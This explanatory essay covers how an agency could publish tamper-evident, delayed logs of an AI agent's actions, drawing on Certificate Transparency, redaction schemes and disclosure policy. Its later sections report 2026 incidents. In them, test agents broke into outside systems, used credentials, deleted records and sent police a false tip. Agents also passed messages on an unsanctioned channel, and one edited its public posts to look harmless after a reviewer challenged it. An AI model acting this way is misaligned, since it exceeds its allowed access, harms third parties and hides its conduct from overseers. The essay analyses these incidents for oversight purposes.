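These methods have long been used on the web. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If an authority signs a false certificate, its holder can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, puts certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate for the site that nobody requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) gives the example of Symantec, an authority whose false certificates turned up in the logs.

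When an authority submits a certificate to a log of the original type, it immediately gets back a signed receipt. The receipt is a promise to add the certificate to the tree, usually within 24 hours. Browsers generally require receipts from at least two logs. Of the browsers Treitz found information on, none checks that the certificate is in the tree. The check would take time, and asking the log about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting.

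Treitz used a formal model and an automated proof tool to test whether, after a false certificate has deceived a browser, the available records identify everyone responsible and nobody else. They do if log operators are honest, but not if an operator can be corrupt, because a corrupt operator can issue a receipt for a certificate without adding the certificate to the log. A feature in Chrome closes this gap. Users who opt in send a random sample of the receipts they encounter to a monitor run by Google, which looks for the certificates in the logs. This lets Google see part of their browsing history.

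The agency's daily list of hashes also serves as a set of receipts, but it protects the applicant only if someone outside the agency saves the list and looks for each hash in later checkpoints.

So far the logs' recorded failures have mostly been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributes only one to a security compromise. In six cases, the log issued a receipt for a certificate it never added. In four, the operator signed contradictory checkpoints, which is what a split view looks like. At least three of those four were mistakes: one operator mishandled a database recovery, another reused a live log's key for a test log, and a third connected a test log to live storage.

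A single wrong bit can permanently break a log. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program calculated the top hash for the first 65,569,149 certificates in a log called Yeti 2022, and the result did not match the one the operator had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes tracing the fault to one entry, then flipping each bit of that entry's hash in turn until the calculated top hash matched the signed one. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong top hash, and nobody can construct an entry to fit a given hash. Users noticed nothing, because each certificate has receipts from several logs.

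The agency has only one log, so it should publish in advance how it will close a damaged log and start another. Otherwise a memory error will look like tampering, and the agency could excuse tampering as a memory error.

The current form of Certificate Transparency is simpler. Aas (2025) explains in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was paying close to a million dollars a year to run logs that kept their data in databases. Its new logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 items each, which an ordinary web server can deliver. They also add a certificate to the tree before returning the receipt, so a log can no longer issue a receipt and then fail to add the certificate. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only the new type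 as in operation.

Ayer recommends both changes, along with software that tolerates configuration mistakes, and estimates that the three together would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Logs of the new type can still fail. IPng retired one of its own in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries.

Certificate Transparency differs from the agency's log because issuing certificates and operating the logs are separate roles. The Go Checksum Database is closer to the agency's log. According to Valsorda, Google both writes the entries and keeps the log, which records the name, version and hash of each published package in the Go programming language. Go's download tool checks every package against the log, so users' software does the checking that few people would do by hand.

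### Redacting a field without breaking the hash

An entry can lose a field and still verify if the agency commits to each field separately and then hashes the results together:

- for each field j: f(j) = H(salt(j), name(j), value(j))
- for the entry: c = H(f(1), f(2), ..., f(n))

Suppose the agency records the server's name in its own field, and the reviewer withholds it. On 2 April the agency releases the value and salt of every other field, but only the hash f for the server's name. Readers calculate the other hashes, insert the one they were given, and check that the result equals c. They learn that the entry has a server name they cannot see. When the agency later releases the name and its salt, readers can check that the name is the original.

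Each field needs its own salt. If the whole entry shared one salt, the agency would have to publish that salt with the visible fields, and an attacker could then hash each of the fourteen server names with it to see which one matches the hash of the hidden field. Hashing each field's name together with its value prevents the agency from later presenting the setting's old value as its new one.

With ten fields per entry, the salts take up about 13 megabytes a month. The agency could instead calculate them from one master secret, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with encryption keys. Their system encrypts each entry under its own key, which it derives from a key for the batch. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys for three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But anyone who obtains the key for the batch, perhaps by court order, can decrypt every entry in it.

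Racioppi also proposes separate commitments for sensitive arguments, so that the operator can disclose them later. But committing to an argument doesn't oblige the operator to disclose it. The agency could keep the server's name secret permanently, and the entry would still verify.

### Apple's log of software releases

Apple has tied its commitments to a deadline and made users' devices enforce the first step. Its Private Cloud Compute system handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Apple promises that the servers keep none of the user's data. Outsiders can test that promise only if they can examine the servers' software.

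Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that the company records a hash of all the code in an append-only public log. Apple then publishes the software images within 90 days or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner, so that researchers can check them against the logged hashes. In the meantime, a user's device encrypts its request only for servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log, so phones would not use a release that Apple left out.

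The agency has no such protection, because its permit server accepts changes to its settings even if they are never logged. It could get partial protection by having servers refuse any command without a receipt from the log.

The 90-day limit dates from the system's launch in 2024, and Apple's page still states it. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software that runs there too and describes an append-only ledger of the hardware, but gives no deadline for publication.

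### Time-lock encryption

An operator can also give up control over the release date. With time-lock encryption, the agency would publish the encrypted entry on 4 March, and the key would become available on 2 April without further action from the agency. In one method, finding the key requires a calculation that takes a known amount of time and cannot be split among many computers. Another relies on a group of independent organisations that jointly publish a new key at fixed times, so nobody can open the entry early unless enough of them collude.

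This would have opened the American surveillance orders described earlier, which stayed sealed because courts forgot about them. But the agency can't postpone the release if a danger remains. If two of the fourteen servers still accept the old protocol on 1 April because a supplier is late with an update, the entry still opens the next day. The agency can't redact it either, because the complete encrypted text has been public for weeks.

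The calculation method's timing also depends on the speed of the computer, so an attacker with faster hardware than the designers expected can read the entry before everyone else. With either method, a flaw in the encryption would expose all the waiting entries at once, whereas a salted hash doesn't contain the entry.

Time-lock encryption is therefore best for fields that will be harmless on the release date whatever happens, such as the time of the action or the model version. The agency could also release most entries itself after 30 days and set the time lock for a much later date as a backstop.

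### What two recent systems cost to run

Protecting the log takes little computing time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their Agent Flight Recorder mainly on simulated agent activity, adding one layer of protection at a time. The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an action and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one action in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the software had to prepare the blockchain posting. At these rates, the agency's 40,000 monthly actions would need about 20 megabytes of storage and less than 15 seconds of computing time.

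They also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions and recorded how often each layer of protection detected it:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree added | With blockchain posting added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
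| Create a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contains its hash. These results follow from the design, so they are better evidence that the software works than that it would withstand a determined operator. The bottom row matters most for a public log, because only the outside record exposed a second version.

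The paper excludes completeness from the system's goals. The system also cannot guarantee that entries are reliable if they were written after an attacker took over the agent's computer. An operator can delay a posting unless somebody is watching for it. The blockchain stores only hashes, so if the operator loses the entries, readers can prove that a log existed but cannot find out what was in it.

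Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, presents PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. A proof for one entry among 10,000 needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as expected. The program loads every hash in the log before producing a proof, so this proof took 19 milliseconds and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. Zhang considers this problem fixable.

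PunkGo protects the log from the agents but not from someone with administrator rights, who can stop the program, change the stored entries and build a new tree. That limit is reasonable for a person who wants to know what an agent did on a home computer. But the agency's readers have to be able to check the administrator, so the agency would need outside witnesses too. It would also want its log to include attempts refused for lack of permission, which PunkGo does not record.

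### What a published hash proves

A commitment proves that a piece of content existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only version. On 4 March the agency could publish two hashes, one for an entry in which the setting goes off and one for an entry in which it goes on, and in April release whichever entry suits it better. To prevent this, the agency has to open every commitment on schedule, revealing at least the entry number. Anyone could then see if the agency had made two commitments for entry 121 or had left one unopened.

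A commitment also does not show that the entry is true. When an agent runs a command under PunkGo, for example, the agent itself reports the result, and the program checks the report's format but not whether the command ran.

Completeness still needs the separate check described earlier. An incident report by the certificate authority Certainly (djeffery, *Certainly*) describes an April 2026 capacity test in which the authority issued up to 360 certificates a second. The logging system could not keep up, and 5,868 certificates lack some or all of their entries in the internal audit log. The authority found the gap during its annual audit.

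## What a publication delay protects and what it costs

The agency waits 30 days because it expects the details of an entry to be less useful to an attacker on 2 April than on 3 March. That is true of many details, but others are just as dangerous after 30 days, or after ten years, and for those a delay only postpones the harm. So for each detail, the agency needs to know what event would make it harmless and whether that event will happen by the release date.

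### Details that become harmless

An attacker can use a log entry about an unfixed flaw to find a vulnerable system. The danger ends when the last affected machine has the fix, and a fixed delay only approximates that date. Suppose the agent switches off the old protocol on one server every three nights, starting with the permit server on 3 March and reaching the fourteenth on 11 April. With a 30-day delay, the first entry becomes public on 2 April, while three servers are still waiting for the fix. The last entry becomes public on 11 May, a month after it could have helped an attacker. If the agency counted the delay from the end of the job, it would protect all fourteen servers.

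A published log may also expose a flaw in someone else's system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The report doesn't name the organisations, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An operator can't repair someone else's server and may not hear when the owner has fixed it, so people who report flaws usually agree a disclosure deadline with the owner.

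Delaying publication is most useful while an operation is still under way. If the agent has noticed a suspicious login and is watching the account, publishing the log entry that night would warn the intruder to leave. Once the agency has closed the account, the entry describes a finished operation, so delay protects less.

Chicago applies this reasoning to police radio, with a much shorter delay. For decades anyone with a scanner could listen live. In 2022 the city began encrypting the channels and offered the public an online feed that runs 30 minutes behind. The city's main reason was officers' safety, since criminals could also listen and adjust their plans. Journalists objected that they would learn of a shooting too late to warn people nearby or to get to the scene and see what the police were doing.

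Supporters and opponents of a delay both have a point, because they have different messages in mind. A patrol car's position stops being useful to a fleeing suspect within minutes, and few other people need it. But a warning about a gunman near a school goes out of date as quickly for the parents as for the gunman. A delay is worthwhile only when a detail's danger fades faster than its usefulness to the people it could help, and a single delay for a whole channel doesn't account for that difference.

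A password or key printed in a log is harder to deal with because it stays dangerous until it expires or its owner replaces it, however old the log is.

In March 2025 an attacker altered changed-files, a component used in the automated builds of software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The altered version printed the projects' credentials into their build logs, which anyone could read if the project was public. More than 23,000 projects used the component. The security company Endor Labs counted 614 that ran the altered version during the day or so before GitHub took it down, and 218 of those had credentials in their logs. Most of the credentials were temporary tokens that expired soon after the build finished. Others were long-lived keys, including some for cloud accounts and for registries that other people download software from.

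If those logs had appeared 30 days late, the temporary tokens would have expired. The long-lived keys would still have worked unless their owners had replaced them within the month, which an owner who hasn't noticed a leak won't do. The agency therefore has to find credentials before release, mostly with scanning software, and replace any it finds. Agents can misuse leftover credentials too. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, comparing three incidents from 2026, notes that several agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reportedly reused credentials left by earlier agents.

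### Details that stay dangerous

Monitoring software usually reacts when activity reaches a threshold. Suppose the agency's software locks an account after 20 failed logins in ten minutes. An attacker who learns this limit can stop at 19 every time. The limit may stay the same for years, so delaying publication by a month does little to protect it.

Deleting the threshold from the entry doesn't hide it if the log still shows each account's failure count. If accounts with 17, 18 and 19 failures stayed open and the software locked accounts with 20 and 22, any reader can work out that the threshold is 20. The reviewer would also have to remove the counts or replace them with a broad range, such as "fewer than 50". The agency could instead have the software pick a new threshold at random for each account every week, between 10 and 20. A month-old threshold would then be useless, so delaying publication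 would again protect the current one, although readers could still learn the range.

Some dangers appear only when log entries are read together. Software suppliers announce their fixes publicly, and the log shows when the agent installed each one. Suppose a reader compares the two over six months and finds that the agent almost always installs a fix between 8 and 11 days after its release. Each entry is harmless by the time it appears, because the flaw it describes no longer exists. But an attacker can infer from the pattern that whenever a supplier announces a fix, the agency will probably remain exposed for at least a week. Delaying publication doesn't prevent this, because the agent's timing from January to June is a good guide to its timing in August.

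Something similar happened to Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides. In November 2017 it published a world map that combined about a billion activities, without names. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that bright lines in otherwise dark regions marked military bases where soldiers had been jogging. The activities were already months old, but the bases were still in the same places. Aggregating the data, the usual way to hide patterns, didn't hide the bases either, because totals protect a secret only when they mix enough different places or people. For the agency, a monthly count of fixes across all its servers would be much safer than a separate count for each server.

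A delay protects a person's present whereabouts, but other personal data can become more dangerous with time. A permit type and a postcode may identify nobody in April, then identify one household in September, after another office publishes a list of addresses with building work. The agency has to remove such data before release because it can't recall them afterwards.

| Detail | What an adversary learns | What ends the danger | Is delay alone enough? |
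|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaw | Where a system is open | The fix reaches the last affected machine | Yes, if release waits for that |
| Operation under way | What the agent or the operator will do next | The operation ends | Yes |
| Password or key | A way to log in | The owner replaces it, or it expires | No: remove it from the entry and replace it |
| Monitoring threshold | How much activity goes unnoticed | The operator changes the threshold | Rarely: redact the number and any counts that give it away |
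| Pattern across many entries | The operator's habits and weak periods | The operator changes its habits | No: publish totals or less precise values |
| Personal data | Facts about a person | Usually nothing | No: redact before release |

A single entry can belong in several rows. In the entry of 3 March, the server's name and the setting reveal a flaw that stays unfixed until 11 April, while the time, 02:14:07, adds to a pattern for as long as anyone keeps the log. The agency could publish the date without the time. The applicant with the old phone would lose nothing, but an outsider would find it harder to match the entry with the server's own history.

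### Swire's model: who does disclosure help?

The table covers only what attackers gain. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, also considers what defenders gain. He wanted to reconcile the military maxim "loose lips sink ships" with the computer-security specialists' rule that there is no security through obscurity.

In Swire's model, the case for disclosure depends on how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Battle plans help attackers a lot and defenders very little, so armies keep them secret. Disclosure helps defenders more when many outsiders can find and repair mistakes, as supporters of open-source software say they can in published code. Information that matters little to either side may as well be public. The hard cases are those where disclosure would help both sides a great deal. For these,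 Swire suggests sharing the information with people who will use it for defence and trying to keep it from everyone else.

Swire also explains why the military and the programmers reached opposite conclusions. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. It loses value as attackers try more often, learn more from each attempt and share what they learn, though it regains some if the defender can change it between attacks. A hidden trap in a field may stop an intruder who gets only one try, but people can attack a widely sold program thousands of times from their own desks, so they soon find whatever is hidden in it.

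By this reasoning, the delay on the entry of 3 March protects less than it first seemed to. Anyone can connect over the internet to the permit server, or to any other publicly reachable server on the list, and find out which protocols it accepts. Reading the log would save an attacker some effort and leave no trace on the servers, but the log contains little that a patient attacker couldn't learn directly.

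An outsider can't test servers that only staff can reach, and an intruder who gets inside the network may not have many attempts before somebody notices. A list of the internal servers that still accept the old protocol would be valuable to that intruder. The agency therefore has a much better reason to delay entries about internal servers than entries about public ones, though its 30-day rule applies equally to both.

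Hiding a fixed threshold gives only modest protection, because attackers can find it by trial and error if failed logins have no consequences for them. Changing the threshold regularly would help more, and such changes are the part of Swire's model that the agency controls.

Under Swire's model, delaying publication can hurt defenders. Other agencies may run the same permit software with the same old protocol switched on. The entry is a useful reminder for them, and the sooner they see it the better. For information that helps both attackers and defenders, Swire's approach would be to send it to those agencies in March and to the public in April.

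The model has no units, so no one can use it to calculate how much help to attackers outweighs a given amount of help to defenders. It also describes the effect of disclosure at one moment, whereas a publication delay is a bet that this effect will change while the entry waits. And it covers only security, so it leaves out the applicant's interest in knowing why the permit form stopped working.

### Thompson's argument: secrecy that citizens can judge

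In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that some policies citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in public, but that citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. He doesn't think either secrecy or accountability should always take priority. In his view, secrecy can be compatible with democracy if it is limited, for example by ending after a time, or by covering particular cases while the general policy stays public.

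Thompson adds that officials may keep a policy secret only if they make that decision openly. Citizens then know that a secret exists and why, and can challenge the reasons without knowing what the secret is.

The agency's announced 30-day delay does fairly well on this test. To satisfy Thompson, though, the agency would also have to publish its reasons for choosing 30 days and for removing certain kinds of detail, and let people object before it adopts these rules.

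The agency can't justify permanent redactions as temporary secrecy, so it would have to justify them as particulars of a policy whose general terms are public. For example, it could disclose that its software locks accounts after repeated failed logins, who sets the threshold, and how often they review it, while keeping the threshold secret.

Anthropic's handling of its incidents in July 2026 meets half of the test. Anthropic said that it was withholding most of the transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. That may be a good reason, but Anthropic gave no release date. It promised to work towards releasing the transcripts "once we are able", so outsiders cannot tell when the release is overdue.

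Even a properly declared delay can keep information from people until it is too late to prevent a loss. Suppose the applicant's permit application is due on 20 March. The form won't open on the old phone, the applicant misses the deadline, and the log entry with the reason is published on 2 April. The entry may help with an appeal and may embarrass the agency into taking more care, but the applicant needed a warning before the deadline. Thompson's argument is about holding officials to account, and doing so afterwards can't replace that warning.

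The agency could have given that warning without weakening its security. On 3 March, it could have posted a notice on the permit page that the form no longer worked on some older phones and that applicants could use the office's computers, without mentioning the protocol or the other thirteen servers. The delay should apply to what the public log reveals, not to what the agency tells people affected by an action.

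### Late detection and late publication in 2026

In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI agents under test had acted on other people's systems. Their accounts show the difference between late detection, when the operator doesn't know what its agent did, and late publication, when the operator knows but the public doesn't.

| Incident | When the agents acted | Detection | First public account | Time undetected | From detection to publication |
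|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July, after unnoticed activity since May | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Days for the intrusion; about two months for the earlier activity | Five days between the two statements |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | About three months | 6 days |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | About seven months | Between 9 and 39 days |
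| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Less than four days | 7 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks in an environment it believed was sealed. According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), agents had already been using part of OpenAI's infrastructure as an unsanctioned message board since May, mostly in readable English, without OpenAI detecting it.

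The full explanation came in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's first statement, in OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the meantime, Arnold and Llerena could not tell how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, or how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach. They argue that without those facts, nobody outside OpenAI could judge how alarming the incident was.

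Anthropic's incidents were almost entirely a problem of late detection. Anthropic found three incidents on 24 July. On the 27th it notified the affected organisations, except one that it still had not reached when it published on the 30th. The two it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic found a fourth incident, older than the other three, while assembling material for METR. The July search had missed it because it left out some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

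Records of all four incidents existed from the start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally used automated review afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. In contrast, the UK AI Security Institute caught its own incident within four days because general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic.

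The Philadelphia case involved delays in both detection and disclosure. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website for unsolved murders and suggested that it might have information about one of them. The submission was marked as spam, and no investigator saw it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

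A public log with a 30-day delay would have shown the tip on 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found it. A delayed log can therefore shorten the time an action goes unnoticed, if the operator takes longer than the delay to find it and someone outside is checking the log. The obvious reader would have been the police department, which could have run a standing search for its own web address. That search works only if the published entry includes the address, and Anthropic removed the names of outside organisations from its October report. Such redactions can protect an organisation from attackers, but they can also prevent it from finding entries about itself.

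### What people lose while they wait

People can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. In the most serious of Anthropic's three July incidents, Claude obtained a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. A company that knows this can change its passwords and warn the people in the database. Anthropic's first three incidents began in April, so for up to three months the companies had no reason to do either. Late detection caused nearly all of that delay. If Anthropic had found an incident in April but chosen to withhold the news for 30 days, that choice would have left the affected company just as unable to respond during that time. Notifying those affected privately prevents this, if the operator can identify and reach them all.

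Errors also repeat while others don't know about them. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in environments that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. If Anthropic had discovered the January incident in January, it could have checked the partner's other tests before April.

News of a failure can also lead others to find similar failures. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had published its statement two days earlier, and it found the three incidents within a day. If OpenAI had waited 30 days, until 20 August, and told nobody privately, the companies that Claude had attacked would probably not have learned of the attacks for another month. This is the best evidence from 2026 that early publication has practical value. But it didn't prevent the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which began four days after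 OpenAI's statement. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access in that test, so news of a faulty barrier elsewhere was of little use.

A delay also lets the operator give the first account. Hugging Face avoided this because it had detected the intrusion and could give its own account. The organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing, so Anthropic decided when to publish and what to include. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. Axios relied on Anthropic's account when it corrected its story to remove the suggestion that the models had escaped.

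Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its explanation. In its September assessment, it said the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also mentioned that one model had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out. Anthropic admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

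An early account is more likely to be wrong, which is a reason for delay unrelated to attackers. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but for six weeks outsiders had little they could use to test the original version. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complains that Anthropic would not provide information that members of Congress had requested, and asks for a complete timeline.

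An action log eases the conflict between speed and accuracy because the record and its interpretation can be published separately. An entry such as "The agent deleted records at 14:10" can be published without a theory about what the agent believed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar division for incident reports. When a full report would interfere with repairs, they propose that the law require a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over.

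Evidence outside the log can change during the wait. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in the UK institute's incident, the agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after a human reviewer challenged it. A reader who receives the log a month later and compares it with those posts would find the edited versions, unless somebody had saved the originals.

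## How long the delay should last

The agency chose a 30-day delay without looking at individual entries. Some entries are harmless by the next morning, while those about the fourteen servers could help an attacker until 11 April. The agency could keep its fixed delay, release each entry when some event ends the danger, or release it after that event or on a set date, whichever comes first.

### Fixed delays, events and outer limits

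A fixed delay is the easiest rule to check. Anyone can count 30 days from 3 March and complain on 3 April if the entry is missing. But the operator can plan around a date it knows in advance. If councillors vote on the agent's budget on 25 March, an official who expects criticism of a change can have the agent make the change after 23 February so that the entry appears after the vote. A fixed delay also means that the entry is published on 2 April even though three servers are still unfixed.

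Tying publication to an event, such as the last server receiving the fix, follows the danger more closely than a fixed delay does. But somebody has to declare that the event has happened, and that is usually the operator. An operator could withhold the log for a year because of one forgotten server.

Whoever sets the delay could also choose a convenient event to end it. For a software flaw, "fixed" can mean that the original maker has written a fix, that the companies building on its code have shipped that fix, or that users have installed it. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, calls the time between the first two the "upstream patch gap".

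An outer limit prevents an endless wait because the entry is published at the event or on the set date, whichever is earlier. Operators may then treat the last permitted day as the normal one, ask for extensions, or put an awkward entry in a category with a later limit. They can also declare the danger over after a superficial repair. Willis (2020) complains that software makers too often patched the reported flaw without fixing its cause, so attackers could make their methods work again with small changes.

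### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the total cost of a fixed delay of D days:

C(D) = A·exp(−kD) + b·D

A is the harm if the details are published while the danger remains, and b is the harm to the public from each day of delay. In the model, a delay that is still useful has the same chance of losing its value each day. It loses its value when somebody fixes the flaw, at a daily rate f, or when other people find the flaw themselves, at a daily rate r. The combined rate is k = f + r, and exp(−kD) is the chance that secrecy still matters on day D.

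A longer delay lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest when one more day of silence costs exactly as much as the risk it removes:

D = ln(A·k/b)/k

This applies when A·k is greater than b. Otherwise the operator should publish at once.

Suppose that early exposure is as bad as 100 days of silence (A = 100, b = 1) and that a fix takes 30 days on average (f = 1/30):

| Average time until others find the flaw | Best delay | Cost at the best delay | Cost at 30 days | Cost at 90 days |
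|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never do (r = 0) | 36 days | 66 | 67 | 95 |
| 30 days (r = 1/30) | 28 days | 43 | 44 | 90 |
| 10 days (r = 1/10) | 19 days | 27 | 32 | 90 |

The faster others find the flaw, the shorter the delay should be. Missing the best length by a week makes little difference, but a 90-day delay does nearly as much harm as publishing immediately, which is set at 100 on the harm scale.

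With these values of A and b, a fixed delay of more than 37 days is never the best choice, whatever k is. The general maximum is A/(e·b), where e is about 2.718. A short delay is enough if the danger ends quickly, and waiting achieves little if the danger hardly ever ends, as with a fixed monitoring threshold. A fixed delay of 90 days could be best only if early exposure were at least as bad as about 245 days of silence.

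The formula is for an operator who has to choose the date without seeing whether the danger has ended. An operator who can see this does much better with an event rule. In the first row of the table, it would wait 30 days on average and never expose a live flaw, for a loss of 30 instead of 66. Under the model, it should even wait forever if necessary, because each further day offers the same chance of a fix. The model leaves out two reasons for an outer limit. Outsiders can't be sure that the operator is honest about the event, and nobody is probably working on a flaw that has stayed open for months.

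In the model, the problem also ends when someone else discovers the flaw. If that person is a criminal, silence becomes more harmful, because the people at risk don't know to protect themselves. This is a reason for a shorter delay. But publication might inform every other attacker, which one criminal's discovery doesn't do. The daily harm from silence also varies. For the applicant with the old phone, most of it falls on 20 March, when the permit application is due.

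The most important omission is that a deadline can speed up the repair. In the first row, cutting the delay from 36 days to 18 would raise the cost from 66 to 73 if nothing else changed. If the earlier deadline also led the maker to fix the flaw in 15 days on average, the cost would fall to 48. The choice of delay therefore depends heavily on how software makers respond to deadlines, and the best evidence of that comes from people who report software flaws.

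### Project Zero's deadlines

Before Project Zero began in 2014, its researchers had spent over a decade letting software makers decide when the details of a flaw could appear. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019) in a list of answers about its policy that it later updated. The team therefore set a disclosure window, a period after which it publishes the details even if the maker has no fix. Since then it has changed the rule several times:

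| Rule in force | Release if the flaw is still open | Release if the maker fixes it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2019 | Day 90 | When the fix comes out |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026 ("90+30") | Day 90 | 30 days after the fix |
| From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Until 2019, Project Zero's rule was to publish a flaw once it considered the flaw fixed, or when an outer time limit was reached, whichever came first. Makers complained that they couldn't predict when Project Zero would consider a flaw fixed, especially if they were dealing with more than one of its researchers.

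The fixed 90-day delay of 2020 removed that argument. It was also meant to reward speed, since if a maker produced a fix on day 20, users would have 70 days to install it before the details appeared. But Willis (2021) reports no significant change in how quickly makers produced fixes. Makers also kept objecting that details came out before most users had updated.

Project Zero therefore separated the two periods in 2021, allowing 90 days to write the fix and 30 more for people to install it. Willis expected to shorten both, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022. (Multiples of seven keep deadlines off weekends.) But Project Zero had shortened neither period by November 2026.

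Makers usually met the deadline. From February 2015, they could ask for 14 extra days if a fix was nearly ready. Of 1,927 flaws reported between then and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. It has made few exceptions, extending the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest took 216 days and covered Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

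A maximum delay can work if whoever enforces it has no stake in the delay. Project Zero mostly reports flaws in other companies' products, so it has little reason to hide them, but the agency would be enforcing a deadline on itself.

### Why the windows are getting shorter

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) attributes Project Zero's return to a fixed delay to three effects of large language models. The models make it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. They also let attackers work out a flaw almost immediately by reading its fix. Finally, they have increased the number of reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

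The first effect raises r in the model, which shortens the best delay. The second removes most of the reason for waiting after a fix, because anyone able to analyse the fix already has the details. The third is mainly administrative. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a maker to agree whether a flaw was fixed, and it can't do that for hundreds of reports. It will still track fixes and tell makers about incomplete ones, but whether a flaw is fixed no longer affects the release date.

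Project Zero consulted the makers that receive most of its reports. They mainly objected that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still improving their processes. They also warned that they might have to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded to these concerns by choosing to shorten the deadline in stages.

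The worry about priorities has some basis, since Project Zero acknowledged years ago that some makers put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. It argued that more researchers should set deadlines, which would force makers to rank flaws by their effects. That seems optimistic for a small open-source project, whose one or two volunteers may have more deadlines than they can meet.

The new policy is also in tension with Project Zero's earlier defense of its deadlines. Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helped attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill, and anyone with that skill could find other flaws. Language models weaken this argument because they supply part of the skill. If more makers miss a 30-day deadline than missed a 90-day one, attackers will also have more published, unfixed flaws to choose from. The shorter deadline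 is justified only if faster fixes outweigh that extra exposure.

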